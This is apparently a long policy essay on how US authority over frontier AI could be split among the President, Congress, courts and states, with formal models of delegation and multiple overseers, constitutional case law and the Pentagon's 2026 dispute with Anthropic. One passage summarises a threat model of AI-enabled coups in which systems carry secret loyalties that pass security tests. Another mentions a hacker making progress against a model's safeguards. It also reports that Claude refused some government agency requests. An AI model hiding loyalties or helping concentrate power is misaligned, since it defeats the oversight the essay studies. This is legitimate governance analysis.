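The inspector general looks the most vulnerable of these safeguards. Schneier and Sanders (2025) note in *AI in Government* that the administration fired agency inspectors general during DOGE's campaign. Congress's own experts are safer because the President cannot dismiss them. Deadlines that end a power unless somebody votes to continue it are also safer.

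### Officials who can refuse

A president who wants something illegal done has to find people willing to do it. Soldiers and civil servants may refuse because of their own values. The law also protects them from punishment for refusing illegal orders, and a later president's prosecutors may charge them if they comply. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI systems would, by default, have no such incentives to refuse, because agencies would optimise them for obedience.

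Government wrongdoing would also be easier to hide if AI systems carried it out. The public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up, and officials with something to hide might prefer to use a system that cannot report them. Such systems could also finish an unlawful operation before a judge had time to stop it. If the government used one to hack a rival politician, for example, it might be impossible to prove that the government was responsible.

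Much of this argument depends on the words "by default". Developers already train commercial models to refuse certain requests, such as help with biological weapons, so a government that buys one gets a model that will refuse some requests. But the developer chose those refusals, and a large customer can ask for a version without them. A better objection is that officials obstruct lawful policies as well as unlawful ones. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a president's ability to carry out his programme has significant benefits. The argument is therefore strongest for work in which obeying an illegal order could deprive people of their liberty or their lives, and much weaker for processing pension claims.

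A proposal by O'Keefe, research director at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), follows this distinction. The Senate confirms heads of departments but not ordinary staff, because it has no time to examine everyone. O'Keefe reasons that if one AI system could do most of a department's work, its design would matter at least as much as the choice of department head, so Congress should examine it too.

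1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. It bans AI from them unless a statute allows it.
2. It exempts narrow AI tools, along with all testing and development, and pays generously for prototypes.
3. The executive builds and tests a system, then sends Congress a description of its design, safeguards, test results, permitted users and permitted purposes.
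4. The two branches negotiate, and Congress votes on an ordinary bill that approves that system only. The bill can add an expiry date, reporting duties and a list of changes that agencies may make without returning to Congress.

Federal employees who wilfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties, as would suppliers who wilfully helped them.

O'Keefe prefers case-by-case approval to detailed rules because no legislature can foresee every choice that goes into an AI system, and a clever system might exploit any gaps in the rules. Judging a finished system is easier than writing those rules in advance. Senators do something similar when they assess a nominee's character, which no statute could define.

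Approval would be harder to get than the comparison with confirmation suggests. The Senate can confirm an officer by itself, but this bill would have to pass both houses, and the President would have to sign whatever conditions they had added. The original ban would probably face a veto as well. O'Keefe concedes that Congress is unpopular and gridlocked, but finds it hard to imagine an automated executive turning out well without more oversight. This is a reason to want Congress's approval, but it doesn't show that Congress could manage the task. To help, he proposes a new research office with secure facilities for examining classified systems and separate majority and minority staffs, so that each party has experts it trusts. He admits that this is unlikely to be enough by itself.

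### Who can use the most capable models

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take the argument about refusal to its extreme in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize a government has always needed the help of many people. Sufficiently advanced AI could end that need in three ways:

- Political or military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal to them personally.
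- The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into its systems, which would pass security tests and act only once the armed forces depended on them.
- A few officials or executives could keep to themselves models with superhuman skill at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design, and use them to gather power until a coup was possible.

The paper is about AI that is more capable than people across many fields, so its warning is about the future and is more speculative than Rozenshtein's.

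Exclusive access bears most directly on who should govern frontier AI. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers share their best systems with several stakeholders, and that governments buy AI for critical functions from several independent suppliers. They also want AI systems audited for secret loyalties. These measures require that more than one institution can use and inspect the best models, and that neither a president nor a chief executive can shut the others out. Congress would not have to run AI policy.

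Robert Wright, who writes the newsletter Nonzero, wrote that a president could in theory put the most powerful AI "to repressive ends" while keeping it from "rival power centers". He saw a mild version of such exclusive access in the summer of 2026, when the administration had forced Anthropic's Fable model off the market but had access to Mythos, which he describes as basically Fable with fewer guardrails.

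Wright found no evidence that Trump had used Mythos against domestic opponents. He thought the suspension might be right, because Fable could help someone engineer a pathogen worse than Covid, and a well-known hacker had reported some progress against its safeguards. In his view, AI is becoming too dangerous to leave uncontrolled, but control of it gives too much power to whoever has it. He wanted Congress to design the restrictions and perhaps help operate them.

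A narrower rule would address much of his concern. It would give cleared congressional staff access to any model that the executive withheld from the public but kept using, and to a record of how agencies used it. Each additional user would make theft a little more likely, but the President could still keep a dangerous model off the market.

### Laws that survive an uncooperative president

In engineering, a system degrades gracefully if it keeps working, though less well, after part of it fails. An airliner, for example, can land after losing an engine. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully*, a magazine essay from May 2026, applies this idea to law. Most AI policy relies on the executive to do the testing, collect the reports and enforce the rules. When a president does not want to do these things, the policy stops, as Biden's reporting requirement did.

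The essay's best example is whistleblower protection. An engineer who sees a model show dangerous capabilities during testing may have no protected way to report it, because most existing protections cover reports of lawbreaking and few laws govern AI. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover workers who reasonably believe they have found a serious danger or security flaw. A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, but could go to federal court if the department had not made a final decision within 180 days. A hostile administration could therefore stall the case for six months, but not indefinitely. The department could still rush out a badly reasoned decision before the deadline, as the essay acknowledges.

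The Asterisk essay's other example is technical staff outside the executive. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until it defunded the office in 1995, and the essay proposes reviving it or building a successor. It also proposes a federally funded network of experts for state attorneys general, based at the Federal Trade Commission. The network fails the essay's own test. Bhagwat (2025) notes in *The unitary executive needs a legislative counterweight* that the Supreme Court has been moving to bring independent agencies under the President. If he controls the commission, he can deny the network staff. Grants paid directly to the states would be harder for him to obstruct, though not impossible.

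Congress can fail too, so the drafters of any such law should decide what happens when nobody acts. Inaction keeps a government AI system out of use under O'Keefe's plan and ends an emergency under Rozenshtein's time limit. Both defaults favour liberty over speed, which is reasonable for domestic surveillance but riskier for a system that defends the power grid.

### Deadlock, companies and government use

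Deadlock is the most serious objection to dividing authority, because it has already happened. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes officials making critical business decisions without clear rules, after federal and state legislators had failed to act quickly enough. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, calls the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". On this view, the separation of powers did not restrain the President, because it deadlocked Congress and he acted in its place.

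Asterisk replies that a crisis can end the paralysis and cites two pandemic-era laws as bipartisan, though only one of them, the infrastructure act, was. The other, the American Rescue Plan, passed without any Republican votes because Democrats held both chambers and the presidency. Bhagwat instead proposes that expert advisory agencies develop bipartisan bills for fast-track votes in Congress. That might stop party leaders from holding up a bill, but the President could still veto it.

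Divided oversight does not have to require everyone's agreement. Deadlock arises when several bodies each hold a veto. If a state attorney general can sue, a whistleblower can go to court and a committee can issue a subpoena, each without anyone else's permission, the others can still act when one fails. The drawback is that developers may face conflicting demands. Economists have used formal models to study whether several overseers improve decisions or merely add caution. In an emergency, one official can act first and the others can review the decision afterwards.

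Another objection is that companies may gain whatever power the government loses. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) divides society's power among people, the state, enterprises and AI systems, and proposes that each check the others. Its claim that AI systems are already a separate centre of power is contestable, but its framework draws attention to the power of companies. If a president cannot act, the decision falls to a chief executive whom nobody elected, and a developer could also attempt the coup built on secret loyalties. Still, dividing public authority need not reduce the total. Congress could give inspectors a power to examine models that no official has today, and make them answer to a court as well as to the President. The objection has more force against a division that leaves nobody with enough authority to stand up to a large developer.

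Finally, Rozenshtein and O'Keefe mostly fear the government's own use of AI, which is separate from how it regulates developers. Congress could ban AI from criminal investigations and still let the President decide which models companies may release. It could also write every safety standard for developers and leave the President free to automate the civil service. Their arguments therefore give little direct support for having Congress, rather than the Commerce Department, decide how a company should test for cyber capabilities.

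One good reason to divide authority is to keep decisions about releasing models away from the agencies that use them. Asterisk accuses the Defense Department of retaliating against Anthropic, by trying to designate it a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. An official who could also hold up the company's next release would have a stronger threat to make. The NSA currently decides which models count as covered and is also a customer for them.

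## What formal models say about delegation and multiple overseers

Economists and political scientists have built simple mathematical models of parts of this dispute. The models help identify which facts matter. Two that matter a great deal are how far the President's aims differ from those of Congress, and whether the people who check a decision have evidence of their own. The models cannot settle how dangerous an AI system is or how far to trust a president.

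### When Congress gains by delegating

Congress delegates decisions to agencies that know more than it does, but it hesitates because they may want different policies. *Delegating Powers*, by the political scientists Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), presents the standard model of this trade-off.

Suppose Congress must set by statute how many weeks of testing a frontier model needs before release. The right answer will be either 7 or 13 weeks, with equal probability, depending on how dangerous the next generation turns out to be, and Congress must choose before anyone knows. Its best choice is 10 weeks, which will be wrong by 3 weeks either way. Theorists usually square the error, so that one large mistake counts for more than several small ones. Congress's expected loss is therefore 9. In general, a legislature that must act without knowing a shock (here, how dangerous the models turn out to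 be) expects to lose s², the shock's variance, or average squared distance from what the legislature expected. In this example, s is 3 weeks.

An agency can wait until it knows the right answer. But suppose this agency works for a president who dislikes delay and always wants d weeks less testing than Congress would. If d is 2, the agency will require 5 weeks when the right answer is 7, or 11 when it is 13. It is wrong by 2 each time, for a loss of d², or 4. Congress would lose 9 by writing the rule itself, so it should delegate. If d is 4, the agency will require 3 weeks or 9, for a loss of 16, and Congress should write the rule itself even though it doesn't know the right answer. Congress should delegate when d² is smaller than s², its loss from writing the rule itself.

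Congress can often do better than either extreme by delegating within limits. Suppose the statute sets a minimum of 7 weeks and lets the agency require more. When 7 weeks is right, the agency has to require 7 and makes no error. When 13 is right, it still requires d weeks too few, so the average loss is half of d².

| Arrangement | Average loss if d = 2 | Average loss if d = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Congress fixes 10 weeks | 9 | 9 |
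| The agency decides freely | 4 | 16 |
| The agency decides, with a minimum of 7 weeks | 2 | 8 |

The minimum helps because it rules out only what Congress would never want, which is anything under 7 weeks. Laussel and Long (2019) proved a related result for voters who know neither the state of the world nor what the politician they elect wants. Those voters do best to set both a minimum and a maximum, and to set them further apart when the state of the world is harder to predict. Frontier AI is very hard to predict, which is a reason to give officials a wide range.

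The example also shows a weakness of minimum standards. The 7-week minimum corrects the agency only when the AI models are fairly safe, and the agency still tests dangerous models too briefly. The example also uses squared error, which counts too little testing as no worse than too much. If Congress feared too little testing more, it should set a higher minimum.

Congress can also control how an agency decides. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to administrative law for ways to supervise AI systems that help govern AI. He points out that judges who cannot assess a technical conclusion can still check whether the agency gave its real reasons and considered all the evidence. This review would make it harder for an agency to defend testing for 3 weeks when its own files supported 13, though it would not change what the agency wants.

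All of this assumes that Congress would write a tolerable rule if it kept the power, but it might not. In *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (1999), Epstein and O'Halloran describe delegation as a choice between two flawed processes. They cite the Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930, a statute full of exact numbers, many of which came from the industries it protected. If Congress wrote a detailed testing statute for AI, developers would be an obvious source of its numbers.

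Congress may also be unable to take a power back. Suppose the House wants 12 weeks of testing, the Senate 10 and the President 4. If an agency loyal to the President uses a broad delegation to require only 4, he would veto any bill to raise the number. Epstein and O'Halloran call this "bureaucratic drift." An agency can depart from what Congress intended as long as the House, the Senate and the President cannot agree on a correction.

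Legislators seem to anticipate this. In *The Design of Laws Across Separation of Powers Systems*, Huber and Shipan (2002) list conflict between legislature and agency as one of four factors that shape how much discretion a statute leaves. Their case study of Michigan confirmed that divided government matters. Once Democrats control Congress in January 2027, they will have good reason to write tight limits on the President's officials, which he will have good reason to veto.

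If he does, Congress will have passed nothing and the President will go on deciding for himself under older laws, so the 10-week rule in the table will not apply. In the example with d = 4, a bill with a weak minimum leaves Congress with a loss of 8, which is only slightly better than 9 but half the 16 it would otherwise get. This is an argument for accepting a modest statute, provided that it does not also give the President powers he lacks today.

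### Three overseers

The delegation model has one decision-maker. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied projects screened by several fallible people and found that an organisation's structure affects how their mistakes add up. Their *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) compares organisations where every level must approve a project, organisations where one approval is enough, and committees that need a set number of approvals.

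The project could be the release of an AI model. Suppose a federal agency, an independent commission and a state regulator each examine every new model. Each misses a dangerous model with probability 0.2 and wrongly stops a safe one with probability 0.1. These error rates are invented, and the calculation assumes the overseers err independently.

- If any one of them can stop a release, a dangerous model gets out only when all three miss it, with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. A safe model needs three approvals, so somebody wrongly stops it with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.
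- If all three must agree to stop a release, a dangerous model gets out whenever anyone misses it, with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. They wrongly stop a safe model with probability 0.1³ = 0.001.
- If a majority can stop a release, a dangerous model gets out with probability 0.104, and they wrongly stop a safe one with probability 0.028.

A majority vote among overseers lets through fewer dangerous models and blocks fewer safe ones than one overseer alone. Giving each overseer a veto blocks nearly every dangerous model, but also more than a quarter of the safe ones.

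The best rule depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm they do. Suppose that one new model in twenty is dangerous. With these error rates, individual vetoes are better than a majority vote only if releasing a dangerous model does at least 48 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. A model that could help someone start a pandemic would easily meet that threshold, while one that wrote convincing spam probably would not. So it may be sensible to give several bodies a veto over models with dangerous biological capabilities and use a majority vote for lesser risks. Requiring all three to agree before stopping a release would be best only if the two mistakes did almost equal harm. Sah and Stiglitz proved more generally that a committee should require more approvals when it faces a worse set of projects.

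This arithmetic applies whether or not the overseers belong to different branches of government. Three teams under the President would do just as well if they made independent mistakes and he let them disagree. The case for Congress or the states has to be that they are more likely than such teams to make independent mistakes and to be free to disagree.

### When the overseers share their evidence

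Sah and Stiglitz considered organisations whose members cannot share everything they know, so each member reviews a project and reports only a yes or a no. Overseers of frontier AI might instead all rely on the same set of test results.

If the three always followed the same report, they would be right or wrong together. Under any voting rule, they would then release a dangerous model with probability 0.2 and stop a safe one with probability 0.1, as a single overseer would. The table also gives a case in which the three follow the same report half the time and judge independently otherwise.

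| Who can stop a release | Independent: dangerous model released | Independent: safe model stopped | Half shared: dangerous model released | Half shared: safe model stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer alone | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Any one of three | 0.008 | 0.271 | 0.104 | 0.186 |
| A majority of three | 0.104 | 0.028 | 0.152 | 0.064 |
| All three together | 0.488 | 0.001 | 0.344 | 0.051 |

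When any one overseer can veto a model, a dangerous model is thirteen times as likely to get through if the overseers share evidence half the time. This rule then lets through as many dangerous models as a majority vote of independent overseers would, and blocks more than six times as many safe ones.

A plan that adds overseers without adding tests has a serious problem, because the overseers can all end up relying on the same evidence. If the National Security Agency's classified benchmarks are the only good evidence about a model's cyber capabilities, then a congressional committee, a commission and a court that all read the agency's summary will mostly repeat the agency's mistakes. They could still catch an official who misrepresented or ignored the results. To catch a faulty test, at least one of them would need access to the model and people able to examine it. A second testing team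 would probably improve decisions more than a second committee reading the first team's report.

### Inspections and complaints

Congress is unlikely to vote on each new AI model, so its main job would be to watch whoever makes the decisions. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes "police patrols", in which Congress routinely inspects an agency's work, from "fire alarms", in which it waits for people affected by the agency to complain. Patrols take up much of legislators' time. Fire alarms take less because, as Epstein and O'Halloran explain, affected groups usually know the subject well and are eager to tell their representatives when an agency acts against their interests.

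Congress may therefore control an agency that it seems to ignore. If officials expected every abuse to lead to a complaint and a punishment, they would behave well and there would be no complaints. But there would also be no complaints if nobody were watching the agency, so a lack of them is poor evidence that oversight works.

For frontier AI, the alarms are likely to be lopsided. A developer whose model the government wrongly stops knows at once what has happened and can afford lobbyists. If the government wrongly lets a dangerous model through, the people at risk do not know what the tests found, or perhaps that there were any. A Congress that relied on complaints would hear mostly about excessive caution. Three things could correct this:

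- Disclosure tells outsiders that there is something to complain about. Developers and agencies could publish which models they had tested and the general results, while keeping the details of an attack secret.
- Whistleblower protection helps when only insiders know of the danger.
- Standing to sue, which is the right to bring a particular dispute before a court, lets a complaint have consequences even if Congress does nothing. Federal courts generally require a concrete injury, so people who are endangered but not yet harmed may struggle to get a hearing.

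Trump's order of June 2026, with its largely secret testing and no enforceable rights, supplies little of this.

*Legislating for Litigation*, a California Law Review article on major regulatory statutes passed between 1947 and 2008, found that Congress was much more likely to delegate rulemaking when it also relied substantially on civil suits. Congress also gave the parts of statutes that relied heavily on lawsuits more than twice as much attention in hearings. These findings do not prove that lawsuits improved oversight, because Congress may have taken more care over subjects it thought important.

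Someone also has to respond to an alarm. Hall and Miler (2008) stress that formal oversight procedures sometimes work only if individual legislators step in. Each legislator can hope that a colleague will do it, especially when the subject is technical and few voters are following it. Feinstein is more encouraging in *Congress in the Administrative State*, concluding that oversight significantly affects what agencies do, even though Congress is poorly designed to provide it.

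Complaints work best when the harm is limited and a victim notices it early, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. A model that can help design a pathogen has no victims until somebody uses it, and by then a complaint may come too late. Congress therefore needs routine inspection more for the worst dangers than for limited harms, even though inspection costs more than relying on complaints.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

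The three overseers in the example are honest. Sah and Stiglitz also considered strategic behaviour, and showed that members who are usually right about both good and bad projects should vote with their own evidence rather than against it. But their proof does not consider the option of ignoring the evidence. An official who expects blame for a disaster but not for a delay may always vote to stop, and one who hopes for a job in the industry may always vote to release.

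If one of the three officials always votes to stop and each has a veto, no model is ever released. Under majority rule, the same official raises the chance of blocking a safe model from 2.8% to 19%. If one official instead always votes to release, 4% of dangerous models get through when each official has a veto, compared with 36% under majority rule. If that official were the only overseer, every dangerous model would be released. These results are a good reason not to rely on one office and to be careful about how many offices get a veto.

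Giving each office a veto also means more offices could hold up a release to punish a developer. Under majority rule, an office would need another's support to do this. Overseers can face retaliation too. If a president can dismiss officials who disagree with him, all three may vote his way, however good their separate evidence is.

Sah and Stiglitz leave delay out of their main calculations but discuss it briefly. Projects wait longest when each level has to finish before the next begins. Three tests of 30 days each, the maximum access period under the June order, would take 90 days if run consecutively and 30 if run simultaneously. Consecutive tests do save work for skilled evaluators, who are scarce, because later overseers don't need to examine a model that an earlier one has stopped.

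Speed matters more for a model already in use, and the voting rules can be combined. Any one overseer could suspend the model at once, but a majority would have to confirm the suspension within, say, two weeks. If the overseers' evidence is independent and they have the invented error rates, 99.2% of dangerous models would be suspended immediately, and 89.6% of all dangerous models would stay suspended after the vote. About 27% of safe models would be suspended for up to two weeks, but fewer than 3% of all safe models would stay suspended after that.

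Finally, Sah and Stiglitz assume that decision-makers want the same thing and differ only in judgement. Overseers of AI may disagree about what "dangerous" means. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, so two officials could accept the same test results and still disagree about releasing it. One overseer might count job losses as a danger, while another counted only physical harm. Better tests would not settle such a disagreement, and until somebody with the authority to define the word does so, nobody can say which releases were mistakes.

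## What the Constitution and the courts allow

A president who wants to decide which AI models are too dangerous to release needs authority from the Constitution or a statute. The Constitution does not address the subject, and Congress has passed no general law on it. Judges therefore have to work out what a president can do with his constitutional powers and with laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

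### Truman's steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills because a strike was about to stop production. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result in a separate opinion that courts have since relied on more than the majority's. He argued that a president's power over a subject depends on what Congress has done about it, and distinguished three situations.

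When Congress has authorised an action, the President has his own powers plus any that Congress can give him, and courts usually resolve doubts in his favour. If a statute let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model for 14 days when tests showed that it could disable a power grid, a developer would find a suspension order very hard to challenge unless it violated a constitutional right. The White House claimed this kind of authority in June 2026 when it restricted Anthropic's models through export controls, which are based on a statute.

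When Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, the President can rely only on his own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". Jackson thought that Congress's inaction might even invite a president to act, and that the outcome would then depend more on events than on legal theory. An order to withhold a model from American customers would probably fall in this zone today if the President cited no statute. He would probably lose in court, because he would be claiming an inherent power to command a private company, and the Court found no such power even during a war. He would have a better chance if the order were part of a dispute with a foreign government. In 1981 the Court let the President suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of the deal that freed the embassy hostages, partly because Congress had long accepted such settlements.

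Justice Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the wishes of Congress. He can then win in court only if the Constitution gives him an authority that Congress cannot limit. Jackson put Truman's seizure of the steel mills in this category because Congress had already passed three laws on taking over private property, and Truman had used none of them. One of those laws was the Defense Production Act, which Biden later used to demand reports from AI developers.

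Even a modest AI statute could restrain a president more than its wording suggests. If Congress set a procedure for suspending a model, with a test, a deadline and a hearing, a president who skipped it would be acting against Congress's will, as Truman did when he seized the steel mills. The statement in Trump's June order that it creates no licensing power does not restrain a president in this way, because Jackson's test concerns what Congress wants. Jackson doubted that judges could do much for a passive legislature, writing that "only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers".

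### Old statutes and new models

Presidents usually cite a statute, so most disputes are about whether an old law covers a new policy. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has in several ways made these disputes harder for presidents to win.

For forty years, judges accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still learn from an agency's experience, and they must respect a choice that Congress left to the agency, for example by telling it to set "reasonable" standards. When the Court heard the case, Justice Kagan used AI as an example of a subject on which Congress knows its laws will have gaps, because it "can hardly see a week in the future." She dissented from the decision to have judges fill those gaps.

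The change would have mattered for Biden's reporting rule. The Defense Production Act lets the President collect information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the act. Under the old practice, a judge would have asked only whether it was reasonable to read this as covering quarterly reports on AI training. Now a judge would decide whether it covers them without deferring to the Commerce Department. The government could have cited the words "in his discretion", and a developer could have argued, as LawAI had pointed out, that the reporting requirement had no end date. The case would have been close, but Trump revoked Biden's order before a court had to decide it.

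The major questions doctrine is even stricter. It requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress for a policy of great economic or political significance, and a vague or rarely used provision is not enough. The Court applied the doctrine to power-plant emissions in 2022 and to Biden's cancellation of student debt in 2023.

The Court considered it again in February 2026, in a case about tariffs. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allows a president to "regulate … importation" in an emergency. Trump claimed that drug trafficking and trade deficits were emergencies and imposed tariffs. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) explains that he used the tariffs to pressure other countries. Small businesses and several states sued. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine justices held that a power to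 regulate imports does not include a power to tax them.

The six justices in the majority disagreed about the reasoning. Chief Justice John Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined him in this (Venable, 2026). Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Roberts also denied that the doctrine has exceptions for emergencies or foreign affairs. He suggested that courts should be sceptical when a president cites an emergency to take over powers reserved for Congress (SCOTUSblog, *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs*, 2026). That passage would be very useful to an AI developer, but it does not bind lower courts because it lacked a majority.

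What the tariff ruling means for AI depends on the statute a president uses.

- **Emergency powers.** The 1977 act also allows a president to "prevent or prohibit" transactions, including exports, in property in which a foreign country or its citizens have an interest. An order to stop selling access to a model abroad fits those words much better than a tariff did. An order to withhold the same model from a hospital in Ohio does not, unless officials can find a foreign interest in the sale. The act also exempts "informational materials". In 2020, federal judges blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok partly because of that exemption. A developer could argue that it covers a model's weights, which are a file of numbers, though it is unclear whether a judge would agree.
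- **Export controls.** The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is safer for a president, because Congress wrote it to control sensitive technology. Congress also exempted decisions under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that people use to challenge agencies in court. A developer would be left mainly with constitutional claims and the difficult argument that officials had plainly exceeded the statute. The weakness for the President is that a law about exports gives him much less control over sales to Americans.
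- **Procurement.** A president has wide freedom over what the government buys, but less freedom to use contracts to regulate suppliers. Three federal appeals courts upheld orders blocking Biden's vaccine mandate for contractors' employees. A rule that the Pentagon will buy only tested models looks like ordinary purchasing. A rule that its suppliers must test every model they sell to anyone looks more like regulation.

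Whether an order raises a major question also depends on its scale. Suspending one model for two weeks may not, but requiring every frontier developer to hold a licence probably would. A president's legal position therefore weakens as he turns improvised decisions into a system, which is unfortunate because a system is fairer to developers. He may still do better in court with AI than with tariffs. Justice Kavanaugh, who dissented in the tariff case, has argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply in national security cases, and a president would probably defend an AI order on national security grounds.

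### Independent agencies after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Since the Supreme Court's 1935 ruling in *Humphrey's Executor*, Congress had been able to protect members of some commissions from dismissal. Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without claiming that she had neglected her duty or done anything wrong. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that he could dismiss her and overruled the 1935 decision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

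Roberts gave a version of Hamilton's argument about blame. He argued that the President must be able to remove officials who exercise presidential power, because otherwise voters cannot hold the President responsible for them. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes Roberts as writing that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work but may not "foist those agencies upon the President". Kagan, whose 2001 article had welcomed presidential leadership of agencies, was one of the three dissenters.

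Congress can therefore still create an AI commission, but it almost certainly cannot make the commission independent if the commission is to write rules, stop releases and fine developers, because those are executive powers.

The Federal Reserve may be an exception. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that Roberts named the Federal Reserve and the federal courts as examples of offices that do not necessarily have executive power. On the same day, the Court let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss, keep her job while her lawsuit continued. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, described that ruling as narrow because the Court faulted the administration for not letting Cook argue her case. Congress could try to copy the Federal Reserve's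 structure for an AI regulator, but the Court has previously justified the bank's special treatment by its descent from the national banks of the early republic, a history an AI regulator would not share.

Congress has three other ways to put some authority over AI outside the President's control, or at least to make his control more visible.

Congress could create an office that works for it, as O'Keefe and Asterisk propose. The office could test models and publish the results, but it could not order a developer to withdraw a model. This is because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws.

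Congress could also involve judges, whom no president can dismiss. For example, a statute could let an official suspend a model immediately but require a federal judge to approve the suspension within 72 hours. The judge would need a security clearance and technical help, and might approve nearly every suspension. Even so, having to justify the decision to someone outside the executive branch would give the official a reason to record honest grounds for it.

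The weakest option is to make it embarrassing for the President to dismiss commissioners. A statute could require them to have technical experience, serve fixed terms and publish the reasons for their decisions. The President could still dismiss them, but people would notice, and the Senate would have to confirm their successors. Rozenshtein, who doubts that a president can supervise most officials without AI, reminded Goldsmith of Truman's prediction that Eisenhower would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and "nothing will happen". That difficulty may protect a department with a hundred thousand employees from presidential control, but it would give less protection to an AI testing office with a few hundred, where a new director could soon learn what everyone was doing.

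### Why Congress cannot simply cancel an order

To supervise the powers it delegated, Congress used to let an official make a decision but reserve the right to cancel it by a vote of one or both houses. The President could not veto this vote, which was known as a legislative veto.

The Supreme Court ended this practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. Immigration officials decided not to deport him, but in 1975 the House of Representatives overturned their decision, as the immigration statute allowed. The Court ruled 7–2 for Chadha. The majority held that a vote that changes a person's legal rights is an act of legislation, so both houses must pass it and the President must have the chance to veto it. Justice White wrote in dissent that the ruling would invalidate nearly 200 similar provisions.

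An AI statute therefore cannot provide that a model's suspension ends if the House votes against it, or that a Senate committee must approve each release. Congress can instead pass a joint resolution, but the President can veto it like any other bill. If he had ordered the suspension himself, he presumably would veto a resolution to end it, and 34 senators would then be enough to keep the suspension in force.

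An expiry date avoids this problem because it is part of the law the President signed. Once a power to suspend models lapses, he needs a majority in both houses to renew it. Without an expiry date, Congress would need two thirds of both houses to repeal the power over his veto. Congress can also require an agency to report a new rule and wait, for example, 60 days before it takes effect. The majority in *Chadha* accepted such waiting periods, which would suit testing rules but would be useless for an emergency order. O'Keefe's plan to have Congress approve government AI systems one at a time is also consistent with *Chadha*, because each approval would be an ordinary bill.

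### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, two courts examined the executive branch's treatment of Anthropic, a frontier developer. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used the company's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms permitted some offensive cyber operations but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

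That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a single term allowing "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the negotiations in detail. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

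On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. Otherwise he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from its systems, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal designations followed on March 3, under two statutes.

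#### The government's case

The government argued that the President and his commanders, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations the armed forces carry out. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, the Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in the uses Anthropic feared: mass surveillance of Americans, which he pointed out was illegal, and weapons that operate without human involvement. In the government's view, the restrictions protected nobody but could leave an officer unsure in the middle of an operation whether the contract allowed it.

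Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had proposed that the Pentagon call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of the restrictions, and that an executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. In 2025 Claude had also refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Michael worried more that a developer with strong objections could train them into its next model, and that the Pentagon might not find out until a system failed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made a similar argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda. He accepted that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but thought that a company creates too much uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

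The government also denied that it was punishing speech. It said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly, and pointed out that it had kept negotiating after the company's public statements.

#### Anthropic's case

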